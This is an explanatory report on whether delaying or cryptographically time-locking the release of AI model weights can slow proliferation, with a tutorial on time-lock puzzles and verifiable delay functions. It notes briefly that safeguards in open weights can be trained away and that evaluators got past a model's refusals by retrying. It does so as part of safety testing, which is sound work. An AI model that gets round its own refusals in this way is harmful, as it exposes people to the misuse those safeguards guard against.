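# Can delaying or time-locking the release of AI model weights slow proliferation?

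## What a delayed release is meant to achieve

Delayed release means publishing the weights of an AI model some time after its developer has announced the model or begun to use it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. In 2019 the American company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, as Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, which is strong at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

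Developers who delay a release accept that the weights will eventually become public. They hope that a later release will be safer, because defenders can fix weaknesses first or because the developer can test the model for longer. Time-locking is a stricter form of delay in which the developer publishes the weights immediately but encrypts them so that nobody can read them until a set time. Neither method prevents a rival from publishing an equally capable model in the meantime.

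### Hosted access and publication

A large model is stored as files of numbers called weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them, according to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own page for the model. A developer can let people use a model without giving them these files by offering hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests and get back answers. Some developers offer only a chat window, while others offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model and sometimes fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples. In both cases the developer can see requests and refuse them.

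Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on machines of their choosing, where the developer can't see how it is used. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find ways round them, bar particular users and withdraw the model. Safeguards trained into the weights remain after release, but someone who has the weights can often easily reverse the model's training to decline harmful requests. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests when AISI tested it, and AISI got past these refusals simply by trying again a few times.

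A developer can switch off a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had told the company that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.3 in this way, because it would need the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy of the weights. It released them on 28 August 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, and by 6 September the model's page showed 410,074 downloads, 37 quantized versions (compressed to run on smaller machines) and three fine-tuned versions. The number of people who downloaded the model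 may be lower, since one user may fetch the same files many times.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban can still restrict the use of published weights, because bad actors would have to get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a ban can reach. MacCarthy is responding to the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that people share weights worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would bind only legitimate American users. Hardware is a further barrier. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, well beyond an ordinary laptop.

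The reply works for ordinary companies and casual users, but much less well for a state agency or criminal group that has already saved a copy and can find machines abroad. MacCarthy grants that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem, and the proposed answer is cooperation with China. So governments can make published weights harder to use, but they cannot give the developer back the control it had before. The case for delay starts from the fact that a developer that waits can still publish later, while publication cannot be undone.

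### Withholding, staging and setting a date

Proliferation here means the spread of a capability to actors whom its developer cannot monitor or stop. If a rival publishes a model that is just as good at breaking into networks, that capability has proliferated, even though the first developer's weights never left its control. Letting an outside tester examine the weights under the developer's supervision is not proliferation.

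People who argue about release often conflate policies that work quite differently. One policy is to withhold the weights indefinitely. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, two of Solaiman's examples, were wholly closed to outsiders, with no promise of later access. Another policy, staged release, widens access in steps, for instance from selected partners to hosted access for everyone and then to public weights. Before each step, the developer can look at what happened after the previous one. A staged release need not end in publication of the weights, and a developer that stops permanently at hosted access has in effect decided to withhold them.

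Developers can also set a fixed release date. AISI noted that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced the end of July 2026 for the weights of its model Kimi K3. With a fixed date, the public knows when to expect the weights and defenders know how long they have. But a fixed date does not by itself account for what people learn before it arrives. If testers find in the second week that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can halt a staged release at its current stage, but would have to break its word to postpone a fixed date. Developers can combine the two approaches, as Z.ai did when it named a two-week period and gave selected security partners access during it.

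### Who or what enforces the wait

In every delay described so far, the developer has kept the weights on its own machines and chosen not to upload them. This requires no setup and is easy to adjust, but that flexibility is also a weakness, because outsiders have only the developer's word that the release will come when announced.

A developer could instead publish the weights in encrypted form and give the decryption key to a person, organization or network trusted to release it at a set time or when a set condition is met. Anyone could download the encrypted files early, but no one could use them without the key. The public would have to trust the key holder not to release the key too soon, lose it or refuse to release it.

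The remaining possibility is to trust nobody and rely on a computation that takes time. The essay *Time-lock encryption* is about whether an encryption scheme can resist being broken until a certain date without relying on trusted parties. One answer is the time-lock puzzle, which encrypts data so that opening it takes a long computation that cannot be split among many machines. In *Timelock Encryption*, Melissaris and Romailler (2025) use the term for any method that secures a message until a future point the sender specifies when encrypting it, and they treat puzzles as one of two popular techniques.

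Encryption protects only the published copy of the weights. The developer still has the original in readable form, as does anyone who has stolen it, so a developer that used a time-lock puzzle could still publish early if it changed its mind. It could not easily cancel the release, however, because other people would already have encrypted copies that would open in due course. In this respect, a time lock guarantees eventual release more strongly than it guarantees the delay.

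A search in December 2026 found no developer that had published model weights under a cryptographic time lock. The nearest match was the documentation of Bittensor, a blockchain network, which describes time-locked "weights", but these are scores that the network's validators submit, not the parameters of an AI model. *Time-lock encryption* lists uses from the cryptographic literature, such as sealed-bid auctions, delayed digital payments and contract signing, but these involve secrets that are tiny compared with a large model. Time-locking AI models remains a proposal, and the evidence about it comes from cryptography rather than experience.

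### Staged release in policy

Much of the vocabulary of release comes from Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Solaiman placed generative systems made public between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and every other component. The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit and study it, but the harder it is for the developer to control its risks. The scheme was useful because the debate had tended to treat openness as a yes-or-no question.

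Staged release differs from the other five levels, which describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment, because it is a movement from one level to another. Solaiman partly acknowledges this by placing GPT-2 under staged release while noting that it might count as downloadable today. In Solaiman's account, the time between stages is for work on reducing risk, such as watching for malicious activity and studying possible harms. This period had no standard length, but substantial research generally took several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

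Solaiman also gives the main argument against withholding models. Only a few rich companies can build the most powerful systems, and each restriction on access gives them more say over who benefits. This objection also applies to staged release, because someone has to choose the early partners.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered staged release as a possible government requirement. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists it alongside outright prohibitions, export controls and licenses. Developers would have to widen access in stages while they evaluated the risks and effects of what they had already released. The agency drew on a public comment by Anthony Barrett. He set no fixed date for release, but proposed that developers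 withhold weights until a period of hosted or otherwise structured access had passed without substantial harm and they had enough confidence in their management of the risks.

According to NTIA, restrictions might keep dangerous models, such as those trained on biological data, from people who would misuse them. They would also hamper outside research, including safety research, and might push talent and investment into more permissive countries. The hardest problem for any national delay is that the risks persist if other countries able to build such models don't restrict them too. NTIA also described two alternatives to restriction: building up the government's capacity to monitor models and respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

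The federal government has since preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. This amounts to a staged release in which the government gets access first. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the likely gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find what matters.

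Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also reports that American open-weight models are exempt, but adds that other open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders cannot check these reports.

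If the reports are right, the government asks for early access to closed models, which their developers could switch off, but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall. This is strange if irreversibility is the concern. MacCarthy calls the exemption short-sighted. One argument for it is that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, so a government that examines the closed ones first learns what is coming. That argument weakens as the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, gets shorter. For cyber capabilities, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

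The US government faces pressure both to restrict open-weight models and to keep them available. By mid-October it had placed no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, though *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures such as limits on procurement. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). For now, whether to delay an open-weight release in the United States is mostly up to the developer.

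### Three conditions for a useful delay

Suppose a developer announces a model today and schedules its publication for 90 days from now. The first requirement for the delay to work is that the weights stay closed until then. If someone leaks or steals them on day 40, anyone who obtains that copy has waited 40 days instead of 90, regardless of the planned date or any cryptographic lock.

A delay also works only if the actors of concern can't get a substitute sooner, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the capability the developer is withholding. If another company publishes an equally capable model on day 30 of a 90-day delay, the lock protects nothing for the remaining 60 days, even if it holds. A delay therefore keeps the capability from an actor only until the release date, a leak, or the arrival of a substitute, whichever comes first. That period can differ between actors,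 since a well-funded intelligence service may have routes to a capability that a small criminal group lacks.

Finally, someone must use the delay to reduce harm. Defenders with early access might find and repair flaws in widely used software, or the developer might discover in testing that it should not publish the weights at all. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and a delayed release can lengthen that lag. If nobody repairs or learns anything during a 90-day delay, the same harm becomes possible three months later.

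## How time-lock puzzles and verifiable delay functions work

The ideas behind time-locking model weights began with much smaller secrets. In *Timed-Release Crypto*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Timothy May (1993) asked how someone could send an encrypted message into the future. He mainly wanted to send money beyond the reach of seizure and taxes, perhaps for people who had arranged to be frozen after death in the hope of revival. May also suggested a use closer to the delayed release of model weights, in which a software publisher could lock up its source code and agree to release it in ten years.

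A sender can keep a decryption key secret for thirty years, but May regarded that as ordinary secrecy. In the post, May sought a scheme in which both the encrypted message and the key are in circulation from the start. May proposed splitting the key into pieces and paying independent agents to hold them until the date. Two years later, in *Re: Timed-release crypto and information economics* (1995), May described the proposal as "more conceptual than practical". Like May's proposal, later schemes allow the encrypted message to be public and require only the key to be kept out of reach.

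In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody, not even the sender, could decrypt it before a chosen time. They improved on May's agents and recommended using agents wherever the timing has to be precise. But the paper became famous for the time-lock puzzle, which replaces the agents with a long calculation.

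### Why a weak key makes a poor time lock

The easiest such lock to build is an ordinary cipher with a key short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility. If a computer tries S keys a second and the lock should last T seconds, the maker picks a key at random from 2ST possibilities, so the search takes T seconds on average. At a million keys a second, a one-day lock needs a key of about 37 bits.

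Rivest and colleagues credit this idea to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle and explain why it works poorly as a time lock. A thousand computers can each search a thousandth of the keys, which cuts the average search from a day to under a minute and a half. The lock therefore barely slows anyone with a data center, though it does hold back people with one computer. The search time also depends on luck, since the right key may turn up in the first second or at the end of the second day.

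A good puzzle therefore needs a calculation with a fixed number of steps, each of which requires the result of the one before. Rivest and colleagues compare this to pregnancy, since two women can't produce a baby in four and a half months.

### The Rivest-Shamir-Wagner construction

They chose sequential squaring, which means squaring a number, dividing the result by a large number n, and repeating the process with the remainder. Keeping only the remainder, which mathematicians call working "modulo n" or "mod n", stops the numbers from growing because the remainder is always smaller than n.

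The maker of a puzzle goes through these steps:

1. Pick two large prime numbers at random, p and q, and multiply them to get n = pq. Also compute φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), which the maker will need for a shortcut.
2. Decide how many seconds the lock should last, T, and estimate how many squarings modulo n a solver can do in a second, S. Set the number of squarings at t = T × S.
3. Pick a random key K for an ordinary cipher and encrypt the data with it. The 1996 paper used a cipher named RC5 and a key of at least 160 bits, long enough that nobody could find it by search.
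4. Pick a random number a between 1 and n, and compute b = a^(2^t) mod n. Add b to the key, modulo n, to get the masked key C = K + b mod n.
5. Publish n, a, t, the masked key and the encrypted data. Erase everything else, including p and q.

Anyone who computes b can subtract it from the masked key to recover K and decrypt the data. The solver knows a, n and t, which are enough to compute b, but the computation takes a long time.

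The exponent 2^t comes from t successive squarings of a. Each squaring doubles the exponent, giving a^2, a^4, a^8 and so on up to a^(2^t). The solver needs the result of one squaring to start the next, so the sequence cannot be split among several computers. Some parallel work is possible within a single squaring, but Rivest and colleagues expected only a small gain from it. A faster computer does help, because it finishes each squaring sooner.

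The maker knows p and q, so it can compute b without doing all t squarings, which would take a year for a one-year lock. By Euler's theorem, if a and n have no common factor greater than 1, then a^φ(n) = 1 mod n. Powers of a modulo n therefore repeat every φ(n) steps, and only the remainder of the exponent after division by φ(n) matters. The maker uses p and q to calculate φ(n), reduces the exponent 2^t to e = 2^t mod φ(n), and computes a^e mod n, which equals b.

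Both calculations are quick because the work of raising a number to a power grows with the number of digits in the exponent rather than with its value. In *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, Pietrzak (2018) counts the maker's total work as two exponentiations.

Solvers can't readily use this shortcut because they are given n but not φ(n). Computing φ(n) from n is as hard as factoring n into the primes p and q, which Rivest and colleagues expected to take far longer than the squarings if p and q are large enough. The lock depends on that expectation being correct and on nobody finding another way to skip squarings.

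### A worked example

Take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77 and φ(n) = 6 × 10 = 60. Let a = 2 and t = 10. The solver begins with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The third squaring, for instance, turns 16 into 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 after subtracting 3 × 77 = 231. After ten squarings, the solver gets b = 16.

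The maker does not need to do the ten squarings. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, because 17 × 60 = 1,020, so the maker can get the same answer by computing 2^4 = 16.

Suppose the key is K = 50. The maker publishes the masked key, 50 + 16 = 66. A solver who has reached 16 subtracts it from 66 and gets 50 back. A solver who stopped at the ninth squaring has 4, and subtracting that gives 62, which is the wrong key.

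With numbers this small, the lock is useless. Anyone can factor 77 into 7 × 11 and compute φ(n), or just try all 77 possible keys. The chain above also starts to repeat after four squarings (4, 16, 25, 9, then 4 again), so a solver who spotted the pattern could predict the ten-thousandth result without doing all the squarings. Rivest and colleagues concluded that large random primes would avoid such short cycles with overwhelming probability. They thought that even always using a = 2 should be safe in practice.

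Anyone who knows both n and φ(n) can also find the primes p and q, so φ(n) has to stay secret. Multiplying out (p − 1)(q − 1) gives φ(n) = n − (p + q) + 1, which means the sum of the primes is n + 1 − φ(n). Here it is 77 + 1 − 60 = 18, and the two numbers that add up to 18 and multiply to 77 are 7 and 11.

Pietrzak gives 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, as a typical length for n. The number of squarings, t, also has to grow, from ten to billions or trillions, but this adds almost no work for the maker. If t is about eight trillion and n has 2,048 bits, the maker needs about 43 squarings to reduce the exponent and then about three thousand multiplications to compute b. A computer that can do a million of these operations a second would finish in a few thousandths of a second.

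### Turning days into squarings

The maker of a time-lock puzzle sets the number of squarings needed to solve it and has to guess how long they will take.

The 90-day delay from earlier is 7,776,000 seconds. If the maker believes that the fastest solver can do a million squarings a second, it sets t to 7.776 trillion. A solver who can do two million a second opens the lock after 45 days, while one who can do half a million needs 180. The maker can set the number of squarings exactly but can only estimate how many days they will take, because that depends on the speed of other people's machines.

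For long delays, the maker also has to guess how fast computers will become. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls setting a puzzle in 1999 that was meant to last 35 years. He estimated 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. At that speed, 35 years would have required about 3.3 trillion squarings. He expected computers to keep getting faster, so he set t at about 80 trillion, roughly 24 times as many.

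The delay also begins only when someone starts computing. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer working on it for ten years, so if nobody starts until five years after publication, it will open about fifteen years after publication, or perhaps a little sooner if technology has improved. Because of the computing required, they thought puzzles might be best suited to delays of under a month. A puzzle sets the amount of uninterrupted work needed to unlock the data, which determines the release date only if someone starts at once and keeps going.

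This may matter less than it sounds for a sought-after AI model. Somebody would probably start on the day of publication, and one solver is enough, because everyone else can stop once that person posts the recovered key. But the first solver could also keep the key secret. Someone with unusually fast hardware could then have the weights while the public was still waiting.

In exchange, neither the developer nor anyone it trusts has to be online on the release date, which *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (2023) gives as the reason for using puzzles at all. The solver has to do the computing, and the work adds up when there are several puzzles. In the paper's example, a server receives two unrelated messages, one locked for 24 hours and the other for 40. If the two puzzles have different moduli, work on one does not help with the other, so a server that can run only one chain at a time would need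 64 hours for both. The public would face the same problem if a developer locked several models separately.

### Locking a key rather than a file

The squarings protect only the key K, which the cipher uses to encrypt the data, so the file can be any length without making the puzzle longer or harder.

This is convenient for model weights. A model like GLM-5.3 takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a 160-bit key takes up 20 bytes. With a 2,048-bit n, the whole puzzle (n, a, t and the masked key) fits in less than a kilobyte. People could download the encrypted files long before the release and would then need only the 20-byte key to read them. Decryption runs at the cipher's ordinary speed, so it adds little to the wait.

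Cryptographers use the result of the squarings in slightly different ways. In the 1996 paper, the maker adds this result, b, to the key. In the 2019 talk, Rivest masks a short message directly by combining its bits with those of the result. Pietrzak describes deriving the encryption key from the result, so there is no separate key to mask. In all three methods, the solver has to finish the squarings before reading the message.

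Locking only a key has a drawback. Anyone who learns K, by any means, can share it in a single line of text, and everyone who has the encrypted files can then decrypt them immediately. A model's size normally makes its weights awkward to copy and move, but it offers no protection here because the encrypted files have already been copied.

### Why the maker can always open the lock

The goal in 1996 was a message that even its sender could not open early, so the last step is to erase the primes p and q. Nobody else can check that the maker erased them. A maker who keeps the primes can use the shortcut to compute b at any time, and one who erases them but keeps b or K doesn't need the shortcut.

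For AI weights, erasing all of these would make little difference, because the developer still has its own readable copy of the model.

Downloaders also have to trust that the developer locked the promised weights, because they can't check the encrypted file's contents from the published numbers. The developer could have encrypted an older model or random noise, and the public would find out only after months of squaring. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their version with agents, where an observer can't tell in advance whether the message is junk. A time lock therefore guarantees an eventual release only if the developer was honest when it made the lock.

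A group of people can generate n together so that nobody ever knows p and q, but then nobody has the shortcut either. In the 1996 construction, the maker would have to do all t squarings before it could mask the key, which defeats the purpose. The maker needs p and q to lock data quickly, but knowing them also lets it open the lock early.

### What a verifiable delay function is

Some uses require a slow calculation that nobody can shortcut. Suppose a lottery takes its winning number from closing stock prices, which are hard to predict, but a trader can nudge a few of them just before the market closes. A trader who can push ten prices up or down could simulate all 1,024 combinations and choose the one that wins. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) explains how to prevent this by passing the prices through a function that takes, say, an hour to compute, so that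 the market closes before the trader knows which prices to push.

It is easy to make a slow function. The lottery could apply a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, over and over again. But a player who doubted the result would have to repeat the whole calculation, which might take many hours on a home computer. The lottery needs a function that is slow to compute and quick to check, and that is a verifiable delay function, or VDF. Boneh and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which they presented in 2018. It has three parts:

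- **Setup** takes a security level and a delay t, and produces public parameters that everyone uses.
- **Evaluation** takes the parameters and an input x, and produces an output y, usually with a short proof.
- **Verification** takes the parameters, x, y and the proof, and answers yes or no.

Evaluation must take about t sequential steps, even for someone who has many processors and has had time to study the parameters before seeing x. Verification must be much faster. Its running time may grow only with the logarithm of t, so doubling the delay adds little work. Each input must also have only one output that passes verification. Otherwise, whoever ran the lottery could compute several valid outputs and publish the one they preferred.

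Boneh and colleagues observe that the problem becomes easy if any one of these three requirements is dropped. Repeated hashing is enough if checking can be slow. Earlier constructions based on hash functions were slow to compute and quick to check, but they allowed many valid outputs for the same input. Plenty of mathematical problems have unique answers that are hard to find and easy to check, but many computers working together can solve them faster. General methods for proving that a computer ran a program correctly could meet all three requirements in theory, but producing such a proof took more than 100,000 times as much computation as running the program.

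### Two ways to check a long chain of squarings

The practical solution reused the repeated squaring from the 1996 time-lock puzzle. In 2018, Krzysztof Pietrzak and Benjamin Wesolowski separately found ways to prove that someone had done a long chain of squarings correctly. Both VDFs turn the input into a number g and square it T times to get the output h = g^(2^T). *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, by Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, compares the two.

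Anyone who knows φ(n) can use the maker's shortcut to check h quickly, but can also use it to compute h without doing the squarings. So neither the person doing the squarings (the prover) nor the person checking them (the verifier) may know φ(n), and the verifier must be able to check the proof without it.

In Wesolowski's proof, the verifier picks a large random prime, ℓ, after the prover has announced h. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, so that 2^T = qℓ + r. (This q is not the prime factor of n.) The prover then sends a single number, π = g^q. The verifier computes r independently, which takes only about 30 multiplications for a chain of a billion squarings, and checks that π^ℓ × g^r equals h. If h is correct, the two are equal because the left side is g raised to the power qℓ + r, which is 2^T.

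In the earlier example, g = 2, T = 10 and the claimed output is 16. If the verifier picks ℓ = 13, the prover divides 1,024 by 13 and gets a quotient of 78 and a remainder of 10. The prover sends 2^78 mod 77, which is 36. The verifier computes 36^13 mod 77 = 71 and 2^10 mod 77 = 23. Their product, 1,633, leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77, which matches the claimed output. This check takes more work than redoing ten squarings, but far less than redoing a billion.

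A wrong output would differ from the correct one by some factor. To pass the check, the prover would have to find a number whose ℓ-th power equals that factor, and the prover learns ℓ only after committing to the output. Anyone who knows φ(n) can find such roots easily, and the proof relies on the assumption that nobody else can.

Pietrzak's proof instead halves the chain repeatedly. The prover sends μ, the number the chain reaches after T/2 squarings. This splits the claim that g leads to h in T squarings into two shorter claims, that g leads to μ in T/2 squarings and that μ leads to h in T/2 more. Checking both separately would take as many squarings as checking the original claim, so the verifier picks a random number r and merges them into one claim, that g^r × μ leads to μ^r × h in T/2 squarings. The prover and verifier repeat this until one squaring remains, which the verifier checks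 directly.

In the small example, the midpoint after five squarings is 4. If the verifier picks r = 3, the new starting point is 2^3 × 4 = 32 and the new end point is 4^3 × 16 = 1,024, which is 23 modulo 77. Squaring 32 five times gives 23, 67, 23, 67 and 23, so the merged claim is true. If the original claim had been false, at least one of the two halves would have been false, and because r is random, the merged claim would almost certainly be false as well. A chain of a trillion squarings needs only about 40 rounds of halving.

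Both proofs, as described, need a verifier to send the prover random numbers during the proof. In practice, the prover generates these numbers by hashing the claim and the proof so far, so anyone can check the result later without interacting with the prover. Boneh and colleagues' survey describes an attack on a natural but mistaken version of this step in Wesolowski's proof, in which the prover draws ℓ from too small a set of primes.

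Wesolowski's proof is shorter and quicker to check. It is one number of the same length as n, or 256 bytes for a 2,048-bit n. Pietrzak's contains a midpoint for every round, which comes to about 10 kilobytes for a trillion squarings, and checking it takes about as much computation as three ordinary RSA decryptions. But Pietrzak's proof takes much less computation to produce. The prover can save some intermediate results during the squaring and reuse them, which makes the proof about 8,000 times faster to compute than the chain itself. Either proof is good enough for most users. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project that searches for very large primes, already uses proofs of this kind to confirm that its participants ran their tests correctly.

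Someone still has to produce an n whose factors nobody knows. One trusted person can generate it and delete p and q, or a group can build it jointly. *SoK: Delay-based Cryptography* (Medley, Loe and Quaglia) reports that the Diogenes system let 1,000 parties produce a 2,048-bit n in under 25 minutes, with protection against participants who actively cheat. The factors stay secret as long as one participant is honest, although any one participant can sabotage the process and force everyone to start again. Another option is to do the squarings in a class group, a mathematical structure that needs no secret primes but that cryptographers have studied less.

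### Why a VDF cannot replace encryption

A time-lock puzzle and a VDF can use the same chain of squarings, but only the time-lock puzzle can lock a file. A VDF's input is public from the beginning, and its output is a number that nobody chose. The output is evidence that somebody did the work, and the proof confirms that it is correct. Medley and colleagues divide delay-based cryptography tools into those that let a solver recover something another person put in, such as time-lock puzzles, and those that do not, such as VDFs.

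A developer that wanted to use a VDF's output as an encryption key would have to compute the output before encrypting anything. If the setup was honest, it could do so only by performing the squarings, so a 90-day lock would take the developer about 90 days to make. A developer that had secretly kept p and q could compute the output at once, but it would then have made a Rivest-Shamir-Wagner puzzle, and its VDF proofs would no longer show that it had spent any time.

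*On Verifiable Delay Functions from Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) builds a VDF from a time-lock puzzle, but it is secure only against attackers who have not studied the public parameters beforehand. The construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a program-scrambling technique that Medley and colleagues consider effectively unusable at present. It is also less useful for locking weights than the reverse construction would be, because a time-lock puzzle can already hide a message, while a VDF need not.

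The proofs could still be useful alongside a puzzle. Suppose a solver spends three months on a locked model, recovers the key and finds that the file decrypts to gibberish. People might suspect the solver of making a mistake. With a proof like Pietrzak's, the solver could show that the squarings were correct without anyone having to repeat them or learn the factors of n, and suspicion would shift to the developer. The cipher and the masked key would keep the weights unreadable during those three months, and the proof would add nothing to that protection.

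## How far the clock can be trusted

A time-lock puzzle lasts as long as its maker intends only if three assumptions hold. First, nobody can reach the end of the chain of squarings in far fewer steps, even with many computers. Second, nobody can factor n before the lock is due to open. Third, nobody has a machine that does each squaring much faster than the maker expected.

Cryptographers have reasonable evidence that the chain has no shortcut and that a 2,048-bit n is safe for now. The assumption about machines has proved less reliable. In 2019, an ordinary desktop processor solved a puzzle that was meant to last until 2034.

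### Whether more computers can shorten the chain

Nobody has proved outright that squaring a number t times modulo n takes t sequential steps. Cryptographers assume it does, and they have proofs for restricted kinds of solver. Another result helps explain why they keep returning to squaring even though a hash function looks simpler.

Repeated hashing is slow too, but the maker would have to do every hash to learn the answer, so a year-long lock would take a year to make. In *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (2011), Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan examined whether a cleverer arrangement of hashes could save the maker this work. They used the random-oracle model, which treats a hash function as a black box that returns a random output for each new input, and measures effort by the number of queries to it. They proved that if the maker uses k queries to build a puzzle, someone with enough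 processors can solve it in k rounds of many simultaneous queries.

That attack may need an unrealistic amount of computing between rounds, but they also give a simpler one that doesn't. The attacker runs the ordinary solving program and makes up the hash function's outputs. After the run, the attacker computes the real hashes of all the program's inputs at once, keeps the true outputs and runs the program again. A made-up output can make a run go wrong only if the puzzle's maker hashed the same input while building the puzzle. The maker hashed only k inputs, and the attacker learns the true output for at least one more of them after each bad run, so at most k runs can go wrong. The attacker needs a multiple of k rounds, and the multiple depends on how small a chance of failure is acceptable.

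A maker who spends an hour computing a puzzle built only from hashes can't expect it to hold for a year against someone with many processors. This result does not apply to squaring modulo n, because knowing φ(n) gives the maker a shortcut that hash functions lack.

Mahmoody and colleagues also found a weaker kind of hash puzzle that works. The maker computes k hashes in parallel, then encrypts the input to each hash with the output of the one before, so the solver has to compute them in order. A maker with 10,000 processors, each as fast as the solver's, could prepare a 90-day lock in about 13 minutes. An AI company is more likely than most people to have that many processors. The lock would not depend on n being hard to factor, but anyone with a faster machine could still open it early.

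Two papers from 2020 show that certain kinds of shortcut for squaring would also factor n. In the small puzzle from the previous section, where φ(n) = 60, the solver raised 2 to the power 1,024, the maker raised it to the power 4, and both reached 16. The exponents differ by 1,020, or 17 × 60, which is a multiple of φ(n). Anyone who learns a multiple of φ(n) can use it to factor n efficiently.

A solver who starts with one number and may only multiply together numbers already obtained can at most double the largest exponent at each step. After t − 1 steps, that exponent is at most 2^(t−1), however many processors the solver uses. If the solver has the right answer by then, they must have reached it through an exponent smaller than 2^t, and the difference between the two exponents reveals the factors of n.

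Katz, Loss and Xu, in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, turned this into a proof about solvers that must present every new number as the product of two earlier ones or the inverse of one. Such a solver may also inspect the digits of numbers and do any side calculation. They also proved that, assuming factoring is hard, nobody can derive the difficulty of squaring from the difficulty of factoring in this way if the solver only has to explain how the final answer relates to the starting numbers, without the steps between.

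The other paper, Rotem and Segev's *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, allows the solver to add, subtract and divide as well as multiply, and to prepare in advance for a known n. Here too, finishing in fewer than t rounds would yield a method of factoring. But unlike a real computer, this solver can't look at the digits of the numbers. Rotem and Segev mention that computers can easily work out a quantity called the Jacobi symbol from a number's digits, but that doing so without the digits is as hard as factoring. So a method that uses the digits could in principle shorten the chain, although nobody has published one.

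A lock also needs the result of the squarings to look random until enough rounds have passed, which is a slightly stronger requirement than being slow to compute. The result masks the key, so a solver who learned part of it early might learn part of the key. Rotem and Segev proved that the result meets this requirement against their restricted solver. Katz and colleagues did not see a way to extend their own proof to cover it.

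In both papers, a multiplication modulo n counts as one step, whether it takes a microsecond or a nanosecond, so even a perfect proof of this kind would not rule out a much faster machine.

### The puzzle that opened 15 years early

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, which it promised to open when someone solved the 35-year puzzle mentioned earlier. Rivest's puzzle, now known as LCS35, used a 2,048-bit n and 79,685,186,856,218 squarings.

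Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* quotes the forecast of computer speeds on which the 35-year estimate depended. Rivest expected chips to become about 13 times faster by 2012, when they would run at around 10 gigahertz, and perhaps another five times faster by 2034. He estimated 3,000 squarings a second for 1999, so his forecast implies about 195,000 a second by 2034.

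Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he used an Intel Core i7-6700, a consumer PC processor, and a standard software library for arithmetic on large numbers. It gives the running time as three and a half years, while Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months. These times imply an average of 720,000 to 780,000 squarings a second, nearly four times the rate Rivest had expected of computers in 2034. Desktop chips came to do far more work per clock cycle, though they never reached 10 gigahertz.

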